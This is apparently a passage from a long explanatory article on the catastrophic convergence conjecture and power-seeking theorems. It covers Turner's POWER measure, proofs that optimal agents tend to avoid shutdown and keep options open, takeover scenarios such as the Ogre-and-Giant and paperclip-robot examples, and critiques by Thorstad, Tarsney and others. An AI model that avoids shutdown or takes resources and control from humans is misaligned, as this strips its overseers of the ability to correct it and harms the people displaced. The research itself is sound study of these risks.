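# The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture: do agents avoid fighting over resources until they become sufficiently advanced?

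## What the conjecture says and where it comes from

The catastrophic convergence conjecture is a claim in AI safety research about why an artificial agent with the wrong goal might ruin things for the people around it. TurnTrout (2020) first stated it in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University. He argued that the danger comes mostly from the pursuit of power, because power helps with nearly any goal and one agent's gain in power often leaves others with less. A year later, Jacob Stavrianos (2021), whom Turner was mentoring, wrote *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* and read into the earlier essay a claim about timing, that agents do not fight over resources until they become sufficiently advanced. The two claims sound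 alike but are different, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the other.

### Goals, policies and power

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome and represents the agent's goal. For example, a program that runs a factory might earn one point per paperclip. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other rule earns more expected reward. These are idealizations, and Turner has since become warier of them. His website has a copy of Stavrianos's essay, and in a note above it Turner says it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. His later view is that reward during training works more like a setting for how strongly a system learns from each example.

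Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current position. It depends on both the position and the goal, so the same event can raise it for one goal and lower it for another. In Turner's example, one person builds a settlement, and a second person seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. The usurper can now farm there and trade the goods it holds, but the builder no longer can. The seizure doesn't affect either person's ability to get clean drinking water, which neither can do because the river is polluted. The usurper could give the builder what they want by handing the land back, but being able to do this doesn't give the usurper a reason to do it.

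Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals. Turner's formal measure, written POWER, averages the best achievable reward over a distribution of possible goals. The intuition that power is useful for almost anything is older. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace it to Steve Omohundro, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to acquire computing power and amass resources. Philosophers call such aims convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because the agent pursues them for the sake of something else, and convergent because agents with very different final goals arrive at the same ones. This is the "convergence" in the conjecture's name. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the concept of power played little explicit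 part in Omohundro's 2008 paper or Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper. Later researchers, including Turner, made it central because survival, money and information all look like ways of having more power.

Turner came to the subject through the practical problem of stopping an agent with an incomplete goal from doing large and irreversible damage in pursuit of it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method that subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In one small test world, the agent can reach its target quickly by pushing a box irretrievably into a corner, or it can take a slightly longer path around the box. The reward covers only reaching the target, but the penalty makes the longer path the better choice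 without anyone having to specify that the box matters.

The researchers generated those other goals at random, so it was not obvious why preserving the ability to achieve them would protect anything people care about. Turner said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that in 2019 he had no formal answer, only the intuition that abilities rise and fall together: an agent that dies can do nothing, and one that becomes faster can do most things better. He wrote his next paper, on power, to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so. The conjecture gave a reason to think the approach might scale up. If catastrophes come from agents gaining power, designers could discourage agents from gaining it without having to perfect their goals.

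### The conjecture and its two supports

Turner conjectures that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A reward function is aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what humans want, so one bad policy among them is enough to make a goal unaligned. A Blackwell-optimal policy is one that stays optimal as the agent cares more and more about the future. Turner is referring to what he calls impact alignment, which concerns how the AI's behavior affects people, whatever it may be trying to do. The original version of his essay used the term "outer alignment", which he later called a mistake and replaced. A catastrophe is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want.

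He rests the conjecture on two claims. The first is that as long as humans keep control over the future, their long-term prospects remain reasonably good, so no catastrophe has happened yet. The second is that, realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from humans only to gain power for their own goals.

In defending the sub-claim about human prospects, Turner accepts that human values are fragile, as writers on AI risk have often stressed, but denies that attainable utility is fragile too. He quotes a well-known example of fragile values, a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. He argues that people with energy, time, resources and competence can usually build something good, because much of what they care about adds up across places and times, and a bad event in one place does not spoil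 what they can do in another. Kaj Sotala, a commenter, suggested that some values may themselves be ways of keeping one's options open, since a mind that replays one perfect experience is poorly placed to fend off disaster.

Martín Soto objected, also in the comments, that people do seem to regard some past events, such as the Holocaust, as a permanent and very large loss. This plausibly describes how people value history, but it weakens the sub-claim less than it first appears to, because Turner needs only that people can still make the future better, and Soto grants this. Some readers might focus instead on the word "control".

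If control over the future includes the means to build a good one, the sub-claim is close to true by definition, and the conjecture depends almost entirely on the claim about why agents take control.

Turner says he is "fairly sure" of that claim, but he lists exceptions. Doing nothing may be the only optimal policy for some reward function, and such a goal is unaligned but harmless, at least where nobody depends on the agent. A commenter noted that giving this goal to an asteroid-deflection system could cause a catastrophe. An "evil" goal, which places value on harming humans as such, has a catastrophic optimal policy for reasons unrelated to seeking power. And an AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war by accident. Turner replies that the conjecture is about what makes a catastrophic policy optimal, and the goal does not select for accidents.

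Turner applies "tend to" only to agents that optimize a reward function in the real world or in another sufficiently complex environment with several agents, so the conjecture does not cover a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe. The restriction matters because faulty objectives often do little harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most published examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a misspecified objective and produces something its designers did not want, are benign. By contrast, Turner said on AXRP that if an agent surveys all possible outcomes and picks the best by some rule, only a very small set of objectives would lead it to a non-catastrophic choice. He also doubted that maximizing an objective is a good description of human goals.

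### Objective and value-specific catastrophes

Whether an event is a catastrophe depends on what an agent wants, so any event can be a catastrophe for some agent. Turner imagines an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. The first tied shoe would destroy everything that agent values, and Turner calls this a value-specific catastrophe. An objective catastrophe destroys the ability of many agents with different goals to get what they want. His example is an asteroid strike, after which humans, AIs and trout can no longer survive, build red cubes or look at blue things.

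He thinks most human catastrophes are objective. Suppose a trauma seems to affect only human psychology, leaving people unable to pursue what they value while trout and machines carry on as before. Those people would also be worse at building red cubes and at staying alive, so they would have lost power in general. This connects catastrophe to competition, because if humans depend on widely useful things such as energy, land and freedom of action, an agent with quite different goals has a use for them too.

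An asteroid strike leaves everyone worse off, whereas in a takeover, a machine that seizes the planet's resources to make paperclips improves its own position while ruining that of humans and trout. In the comments on Turner's essay, Charlie Steiner worried that an agent built to avoid objective catastrophes would still have a reason to dethrone humans, since that is about the worst thing it could do to them without harming everyone else. Turner answered that he was not proposing to build such an agent and found the concept useful for thinking.

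Andrew Jacob Sauer objected that "catastrophe" lumps together disasters of very different severity. He argued that an asteroid strike would at least end torture, and that an AI devoted to harming humans would be far worse than one devoted to paperclips, so if the harmful AI were probably going to be released, one should release the paperclip AI instead. Turner agreed, and said he had never meant that every catastrophe was the worst possible outcome. But he rejected Sauer's further suggestion that even a friendly AI would count as a catastrophe because it takes over control. He replied that a powerful agent that helps people get what they want does not reduce their ability to get it.

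### Two readings of one sentence

Joe Collman, another commenter, objected that the conjecture can be read in two ways. He called this a bit of a nitpick, but it is more important than that. On the weak reading, which is what the conjecture literally states, unaligned goals tend to produce catastrophe because of power-seeking, but they might still produce it by some other route if designers removed the power-seeking. Similarly, people who suddenly find themselves on the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but they would not necessarily live if they had oxygen, since other conditions there could kill them. On the strong reading, which Collman took to be what Turner meant, if a goal is not evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. Collman feared that readers would accept the weak version and draw conclusions that only the strong one supports.

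Turner's surrounding text favors the strong reading. He explains "tend to have" as meaning that power-seeking is, realistically, the reason to worry about catastrophe, and that agents do not otherwise seem to have an incentive to do people serious harm. The sub-claim about agents taking control contains the word "only", which the moon example lacks. His plan for safe agents also depends on the strong reading, because the weak reading does not support the hope that an agent which gains no power will cause no catastrophe. When he finished the series of essays that includes the conjecture, Turner gave the conjecture a 70 percent probability of being true. He gave an 85 percent probability that, if it held, an ideal version of his penalty would prevent catastrophe.

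The strong version could also be true while Turner's sentence is false. Collman phrased it as a conditional, which would hold even if hardly any unaligned goals led to catastrophe. Turner's sentence also claims that many of them do, so defending his whole position means defending both claims.

### Ogre, Giant and the two robots

Turner uses a thought experiment to explain why one agent's search for power might hurt another, even when both have the same reward function. In it, two agents called Ogre and Giant each earn reward for gaining power.

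Turner begins with an easier case, in which two agents are each rewarded for drinking coffee. They have the same reward function, but it rewards each agent only for the coffee that agent drinks, so they compete for every cup. Such goals are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who has them, as with the word "I". He says that two agents aligned with each other should want to steer toward the same kinds of futures, and the coffee drinkers do not.

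Suppose that Ogre and Giant both have as much power as possible. Ogre's power is its ability to achieve many different goals, most of which need resources. Giant is also seeking power, so it will protect its own position and keep Ogre away from the resources. Ogre could achieve more if Giant were gone, so it could gain power by removing Giant. This contradicts the assumption that Ogre already had the maximum, so they cannot both have maximum power. Rafael Harth, summarizing the essay in a comment, explained that this is because the resources only exist once.

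Turner then extends the argument to agents that want power only as a means, on the ground that they usually compete for resources in the same way. The extension depends heavily on how often that is true. The argument shows that Ogre would be better off without Giant, but it leaves out what it would take to remove Giant, whether Ogre might lose, and whether the two could divide the land instead of fighting. It also involves no change in capability, because Ogre and Giant are both as good at seeking power as an agent can be from the start.

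The idea that conflict may be delayed appears only in the essay's drawings. In one, a robot that maximizes paperclips punches a robot that maximizes staples, next to a remark that agents who seek power without concern for others tend to push them down "after a certain point". In another, two robots stand on opposite sides of a planet. Turner writes beside them that "it may take a while for power-seekers to come into conflict", and adds that they will fight without hatred, because each is in the other's way.

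In this picture, the robots avoid conflict because there is still unclaimed land. Suppose two robots share a planet with 100 plots of land, and each claims one plot a day. For 50 days, both can expand without taking anything from the other. On day 51, the only land left to take belongs to the other robot. The robots need not have become any smarter in the meantime. A robot that planned far enough ahead might even start the fight on the first day, since it will later want every plot the other claims.

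The prediction that agents will fight also depends on their being able to reach each other. In July 2021 Turner returned to the drawing and described a universe where the prediction fails. Humans live in one half and an AI in the other, and the two don't interact once the humans have specified the AI's goal. The AI may still do a poor job with its half, but it has no reason to seek power over people whose resources it can never use.

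### How the picture became a claim about timing

Stavrianos opened his March 2021 essay by crediting the conjecture with the intuition that "most agents" will "fight over resources" once they are "sufficiently advanced", and said it had not been clear how to formalize this. He ended by writing that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, and that this matches the idea that agents do not fight over resources until they are advanced enough.

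These versions match only loosely. In Turner's drawings, what changes is time, or the amount of power the agents have already gathered. In Stavrianos's version, it is skill. Omohundro's "sufficiently advanced", as Benson-Tilsen and Soares report it, also refers to ability, but it describes when a system has incentives to acquire resources, which need not involve fighting anyone. Turner's explanation in the comments on Stavrianos's essay stayed close to the drawings. He said that when goals are unaligned "in worlds like ours", one person's gain in power means a loss for others after "some point", but he didn't specify what kind of point. One reader complained that the link to the conjecture, which Turner had described as the exciting part, appeared only in the last line.

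Power-scarcity, a term from Stavrianos, is an intermediate idea between the conjecture and the timing claim. It is the idea that in games with several players, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at the expense of another's. Stavrianos proved a theorem for constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In the comments on *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, the authors said they conjectured that the idea holds in other games too. Power-scarcity concerns only the amounts of POWER players have, so it can hold between two players who never act against each other, just as two shops can share a fixed number of customers without a price war.

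According to the timing claim, less advanced agents avoid fighting over resources and more advanced agents do not. The conjecture does not cover the behavior of less advanced agents, because it concerns optimal policies, which by definition cannot be improved. It could be true even if less advanced agents fought from the start out of shortsightedness, or if very capable machines made deals with one another and together left humans with nothing. The timing claim, in turn, could hold if advanced machines fought among themselves while humans kept control of their own future and suffered no catastrophe.

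The number of agents also differs. Turner states that he is considering the simplified case of a single smart AI acting on the world, and he sets aside what he calls structural risk, the wider consequences of many parties deploying such systems. He uses Ogre and Giant to explain why power gained by that one AI would be power lost by humans. A claim about when AI agents begin to fight each other falls under the structural risk he set aside.

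## Why most goals give an agent a reason to gain power

According to the conjecture, unaligned goals cause harm because they lead agents to seek power. It therefore has to explain why an agent with an arbitrary goal would want power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which followed Turner's work on attainable utility, proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid shutdown. The theory describes a single agent acting alone, so it does not cover conflict between agents. Stavrianos later extended the paper's definition of power to games with several players.

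### How POWER works

The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, which leads, sometimes partly by chance, to a new state, and it receives the reward its goal assigns to its current state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later reward. Reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as reward now, and reward two steps ahead γ² times. An agent with γ near 1 therefore plans far ahead.

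For a single goal, the agent's ability is the largest discounted total of reward that it can expect from its current state, written V*. POWER averages this over many goals, with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the fraction makes them add up to 1. Without the fraction, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

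Suppose that every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a dead end, such as shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever and collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to a second state and stay there forever, it will choose the better of the two, so POWER is the expected value of the larger of two random rewards. The chance that both fall below x is x², so this expected value is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. With n lasting options one step away, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1). POWER is 3/4 with three options and 10/11 with ten, so each new option adds less than the one before.

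Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, in which the agent can stay in one state indefinitely but must leave the other after each visit. If the second state is better, the agent can be there only every other step. The POWER of the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step, because it can choose either state for that step. It falls to 7/12 for a very patient agent, because the agent cannot remain in the second state when that state is better. The same state can therefore offer less power to an agent that plans further ahead.

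For a patient agent, the big gains and losses of power come from moves it cannot quickly undo. If an agent can go back and forth between two states in a single step, the POWER of those states can differ by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

In a world without chance, an older measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Whoever uses it must choose the number of steps, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER avoids this problem because the discount factor is already part of the agent's situation. Its weakness is that it depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be in the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest POWER.

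### Why the larger branch usually wins

To show that one state offers more power than another, Turner and colleagues need a result that does not depend on a convenient choice of goals. They start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these reassignments support the claim as oppose it.

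The main example is an agent at a junction with a room to the left, a room to the right and a shutdown state. The agent cannot return to the junction after entering a room. Each room has two states beyond its entrance. The agent can stay in either state in the right-hand room, but in only one in the left-hand room, where it must leave the other each time it reaches it. The right branch therefore contains an exact copy of everything the agent can do on the left.

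If a reward function makes the left room better, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes the right room better, because the agent can do there whatever it would have done on the left. Each goal that favors the left therefore pairs with a different goal that favors the right, so goals that favor the left can't outnumber those that favor the right.

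More goals favor the right than the left, because the right has an option that the left lacks. One such goal gives one point for being in the hard-to-hold state on the left, one point for its counterpart on the right, and nothing elsewhere. The agent does better on the right, where it can stay and collect the point at every step. Swapping the two states' rewards leaves this goal unchanged, so it has no matching goal that favors the left.

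Exact copies of this kind are rare in large environments, especially when chance is involved. A second group of results covers more cases by considering only agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. What happens along the way doesn't affect that average, so only lasting outcomes count, such as a state where the agent can remain or a loop it can repeat. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more lasting outcomes.

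Shutdown is only one of the lasting outcomes an agent could reach, so under most goals some other outcome is better. Suppose there are four outcomes, including shutdown, and a goal assigns them the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Shutdown gets the highest value in only 6 of the 24 possible assignments. With a thousand outcomes, it would get the highest value in one of every thousand assignments. Turner and colleagues give an example from the video game Pac-Man in which going left kills Pac-Man and ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

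The result concerns where the agent ends up and doesn't restrict how it gets there. A robot that prefers not to stay in the middle of a room may still walk through the middle to get elsewhere. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, because once it is shut down it can't go on to anything else.

### When gaining power is a detour

Although POWER is defined through success at many goals, most goals don't always lead an agent toward more of it. The paper gives an example in an appendix, which Turner reprinted in his doctoral thesis. An agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or northeast, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. If rewards are uniformly random and the agent is fully patient, going northeast, toward less POWER, is optimal 2/3 of the time.

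The numbers follow from which outcomes the agent can reach. Going northeast leads to two lasting outcomes. Going north keeps both available and adds a third. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so two times out of three, the agent can reach the best outcome by going northeast, and going north first would only be a detour.

POWER is an average over goals, so it rises if a minority of goals gain a lot, whereas optimality is a count of how many goals favor an action, however slightly. The two agree when an agent faces an irreversible choice between options that lead to separate sets of outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. But taking a resource in the real world may not meet these conditions. It might make an agent more able to achieve many goals and still be a waste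 of time for the one goal the agent has.

### What the authors leave open

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has incomplete information in most real tasks, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform humans. They expect their main conclusions to generalize, but they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, so the paper does not directly support the timing claim.

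Whether gaining power leads an agent to harm others is also an open question. The paper conjectures that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledges that we "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower others. It cites earlier work in which an agent that minimized a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary, while agents that maximized it were helpful. Researchers gave those agents goals about the human's power, but the conjecture is about harm that arises as a side effect of goals unrelated to the human.

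### Objections to the step from usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to this inference. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He finds that the theorems don't come close to showing this. They most directly support the claim that agents would keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which an agent can do without taking anything from anyone.

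He adds that having power in Turner's sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense, and so would one that valued its own shutdown above everything else and switched itself off. This reading of the theorems seems right, and it shows how much of the conjecture depends on a further premise, that when one agent gains power, others lose it.

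Thorstad also objects that the theory assumes agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet models them with a simple form of reinforcement learning that leaves no room for weighing reasons against doing so. Turner had already answered a version of this objection in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He writes that an AI may know perfectly well what people wanted, but will not act on that knowledge unless its objective matches human values. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but says someone must argue that advanced systems would lack the motivation to act on what they understand, instead of building that assumption into the model.

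In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that a system can understand an instruction without taking it disastrously literally, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do over a long task with real resources at stake, since the model only had to answer a question.

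The theorem counts every reassignment of rewards equally, but designers do not choose reward functions at random. Thorstad compares this with meeting an old woman who needs help crossing the street. A person could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would rank a crime highest. This doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one, and adding more crimes to the list would not change that. Turner and colleagues had already partly conceded the point, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

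The less control training gives designers over what a system wants, the more informative the count of dangerous goals is. When their control is poor, the share of possible goals that are dangerous is a reasonable first guess at the chance that a system will have one. Better information about the training process should replace that guess.

One of Thorstad's objections is the Dreamland Problem. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states in each of which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each of the other branches, so by the theorem most reward functions now favor going there. One response is to accept this result, which would mean the danger has an easy technical fix. The other is to say that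 a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same and value them about as little as shutdown. Thorstad sympathizes with the second response, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

The example shows that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. It weakens an argument about resources less, because land, energy and computing power expand what an agent can do in the external world, and it is hard to see how relabeling internal states could make up for losing them.

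The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if one assumes little about how designers build an agent, only a few aims are convergent, and they don't include power in any troubling sense: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could itself close off options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. But an agent might value people as trading partners or sources of information and still want the land they live on.

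### Why near-absolute power is different

Gallow also warns that the claim that power is useful can be made trivially true by definition, for example by defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney quotes this warning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and tries to say something more informative. He models an agent as making choices in a decision tree that ends in one of several final outcomes, rather than as collecting a stream of rewards. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the final outcomes. Roughly, one position is more powerful than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

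Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by treating them as random, with no outcome favored in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because whatever the agent wants, the larger set contains a lottery it prefers to the best one in the smaller set. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power can expand an agent's options in roughly this way, although he admits that this involves a lot of idealization.

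Most real choices involve trade-offs. For these choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent will prefer without some information about its goals. His proof compares the ability to rule out a single outcome, leaving all the others equally likely, with the ability to make a single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent that is easy to please values nine of them at 1 and one at 0. It expects a value of 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 11/12 if it boosts a good one, so it prefers the ability to rule something out. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It expects 1/9 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/4 if it boosts the good one, so it prefers the ability to boost. Neither ability is simply more powerful than the other, and an agent that mainly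 wants to avoid disaster will seek a different kind of power from one that mainly wants a rare prize.

The uncertainty disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney considers can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of gaining this much power. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope to come close and trying is risky, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

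This is an argument for a capability threshold, as a small calculation shows. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, because it could then have its favorite outcome, and the agent expects 0.6 if it leaves power alone and 0.2 if it tries to seize power and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one half. The agent will leave power alone if its chance is 10 percent and try to seize it if its chance is 70 percent, even though its goal is the same. If it expected 0.95 from leaving power alone, it would need a chance of about 94 percent. Tarsney likewise says that agents with very good prospects, or for whom trying has very serious downsides, may not be tempted.

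Tarsney's argument is separate from Stavrianos's argument for the timing claim, which depends on power becoming scarcer between players as they improve. Tarsney's depends on how much power is within one agent's reach, and it would apply even if that agent had no capable rivals. The relevant ability is also relative to that of the agent's opponents, so a very capable agent surrounded by equals could be below the threshold while a less capable one with weak opponents could be above it.

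It supports only part of the timing claim, though. Below the threshold, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals cannot predict whether the agent will seek power, so weak agents could still fight over small gains that suit their particular goals.

Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them asked for different toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. He finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and refuse to defer, but he leaves the formal question to others.

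### Do trained systems resemble optimal policies?

All of Turner's single-agent theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, which he now calls a misconception about trained AI systems. The theorems are still mathematically true, but it no longer follows that a system trained with a certain reward will behave like the optimal policy for that reward.

An agent can end up pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded, as in an experiment that Thorstad describes. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to do so, but it also came to pursue keys for their own sake, and in environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, because even current language models can explain why hoarding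 the keys would be a mistake. However, being able to explain a mistake does not guarantee that a system will avoid it.

Turner had already distinguished reward from learned objectives in his thesis. In one of its opening scenarios, researchers reward agents for completing tasks, and the agents learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these improved their performance in training. He calls the scenario implausibly specific, but it describes a route to power-seeking that doesn't depend on how many reward functions favor it. If gathering resources helps with most training tasks, training may instill the habit directly.

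Another part of the thesis, from 2022 work with Prasad Tadepalli, weakens the assumption that agents are optimal. It concerns retargetable decision procedures, which means roughly that changing their settings can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. Turner reports that a wide range of these procedures tend toward power-seeking, and that useful AI training methods are often retargetable. He and Tadepalli also found that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the amount of power at stake.

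An agent does not have to be optimal to show this tendency. Suppose one outcome lies to the left and two lie to the right, and an agent always picks its second-favorite outcome. This is a poor way to pursue a goal, but across all possible rankings of the three outcomes, the second favorite is on the right two times out of three, as often as the favorite is. The tendency arises because there are more outcomes on the right and because changing the agent's ranking changes where it goes.

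This makes the result more relevant to real systems, but it also challenges the claim that agents avoid fighting over resources until they become sufficiently advanced. If mediocre decision-makers tend to seek power for the same reason that perfect ones do, the tendency should appear as soon as a system can steer toward outcomes at all.

Turner and Tadepalli also speculated that different reward settings would instill different internal goals in advanced agents, and that under most settings the trained agents would seek power. They compared this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities. Thorstad replies that this goes significantly beyond what they proved and needs a separate argument. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theory to trained agents in a 2023 paper. Thorstad says their theorem establishes a tendency to keep options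 open and avoid shutdown, but not a tendency to pursue power as such.

Greater capability would make real agents more like ideal ones if it made them more consistent in pursuing their goals. There is a well-known argument that it would. An agent whose choices don't follow a single ranking of outcomes can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, and training should eliminate such losses. Tarsney, whose own results assume consistent agents, is skeptical of this argument and calls the assumption substantive. Without this consistency, a system could become far better at individual tasks and still not resemble the agents in the theorems.

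### What counts as power for a weaker agent

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues adapt POWER to agents that are not optimal. They note that the original measure gives some odd results. For example, a person could always buy the winning lottery ticket by following some policy, but nobody would say that person has the power to win the lottery. The adapted version replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about.

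One example is an environment with an astronomical number of actions. If the agent goes left, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that knows where every action leads can choose from three outcomes on the right and two on the left. With uniform random rewards, its power is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the right offers it only one outcome and a power of 1/2, less than the 2/3 it has on the left.

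The agent can also gain power by learning, without moving or taking anything from anyone else. At the starting point, its power is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

What an agent can do therefore affects which positions it has reason to seek. An agent that cannot use a resource has little reason to fight for it, just as uranium ore was of little use to people who knew nothing of nuclear reactors. This gives the timing claim some support that does not depend on scarcity. The support is limited because the weaker agent in the example still has reason to seek power. It seeks the two outcomes on the left, and another weak agent might want the same two.

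## The proof that power is scarce among players with opposed goals

Turner's single-agent theory cannot describe competition, so Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to games with several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. Their main theorem shows that if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined POWER is lowest when every player is making the best possible response to the others, and higher otherwise.

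### Power when other players also act

Stavrianos introduces the problem with the example of a team project. Each member has a goal for the finished work, such as getting it done quickly or including a favorite feature, and how well one member can do depends on the others. Her teammates could carry out her orders, which would give her the best result possible, or they could sabotage everything she tries, but both extremes are rare. Teammates usually pursue goals of their own that only partly agree with hers, so a useful measure of her power has to account for what they are likely to do.

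In the comments on *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Turner recalls that he first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will "even against the best efforts of the other players". Measuring power that way means assuming that, whatever goal a player has, everyone else does what hurts that goal most. Turner came to think that this "wasn't quite right". With hindsight, he explains why by analogy with the single-agent theory, in which an agent's power depends on the state it is in. In a game played only once, the counterpart of the state is what the other players are going to do. A player's power is then the best it could do, on average over its possible goals, if the others went ahead with those plans.

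The change matters for the timing claim. If power meant what a player could get against the most hostile opposition, it would depend only on the rules of the game and the goals considered. It would not change as the players learned to play better, so there would be nothing to prove about more and less advanced agents.

Adam Shimi, a commenter, pointed out that under the new definition, working out a player's power requires knowing how the others will behave, which may itself be hard to infer. He granted that the authors partly deal with this by relating power to Nash equilibria, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes a similar approach to the power of people who live alongside an AI system. The people in the model plan for the worst the system might do, but the measure of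 their power depends on what the system actually does.

Holding the other players' strategies fixed also leaves out a player's power to change them. Turner gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who convinces her opponent that she will tear off her steering wheel can bully him into swerving. Turner found this kind of power intriguing but set it aside because he wanted to understand competition over resources.

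### The game and the measure

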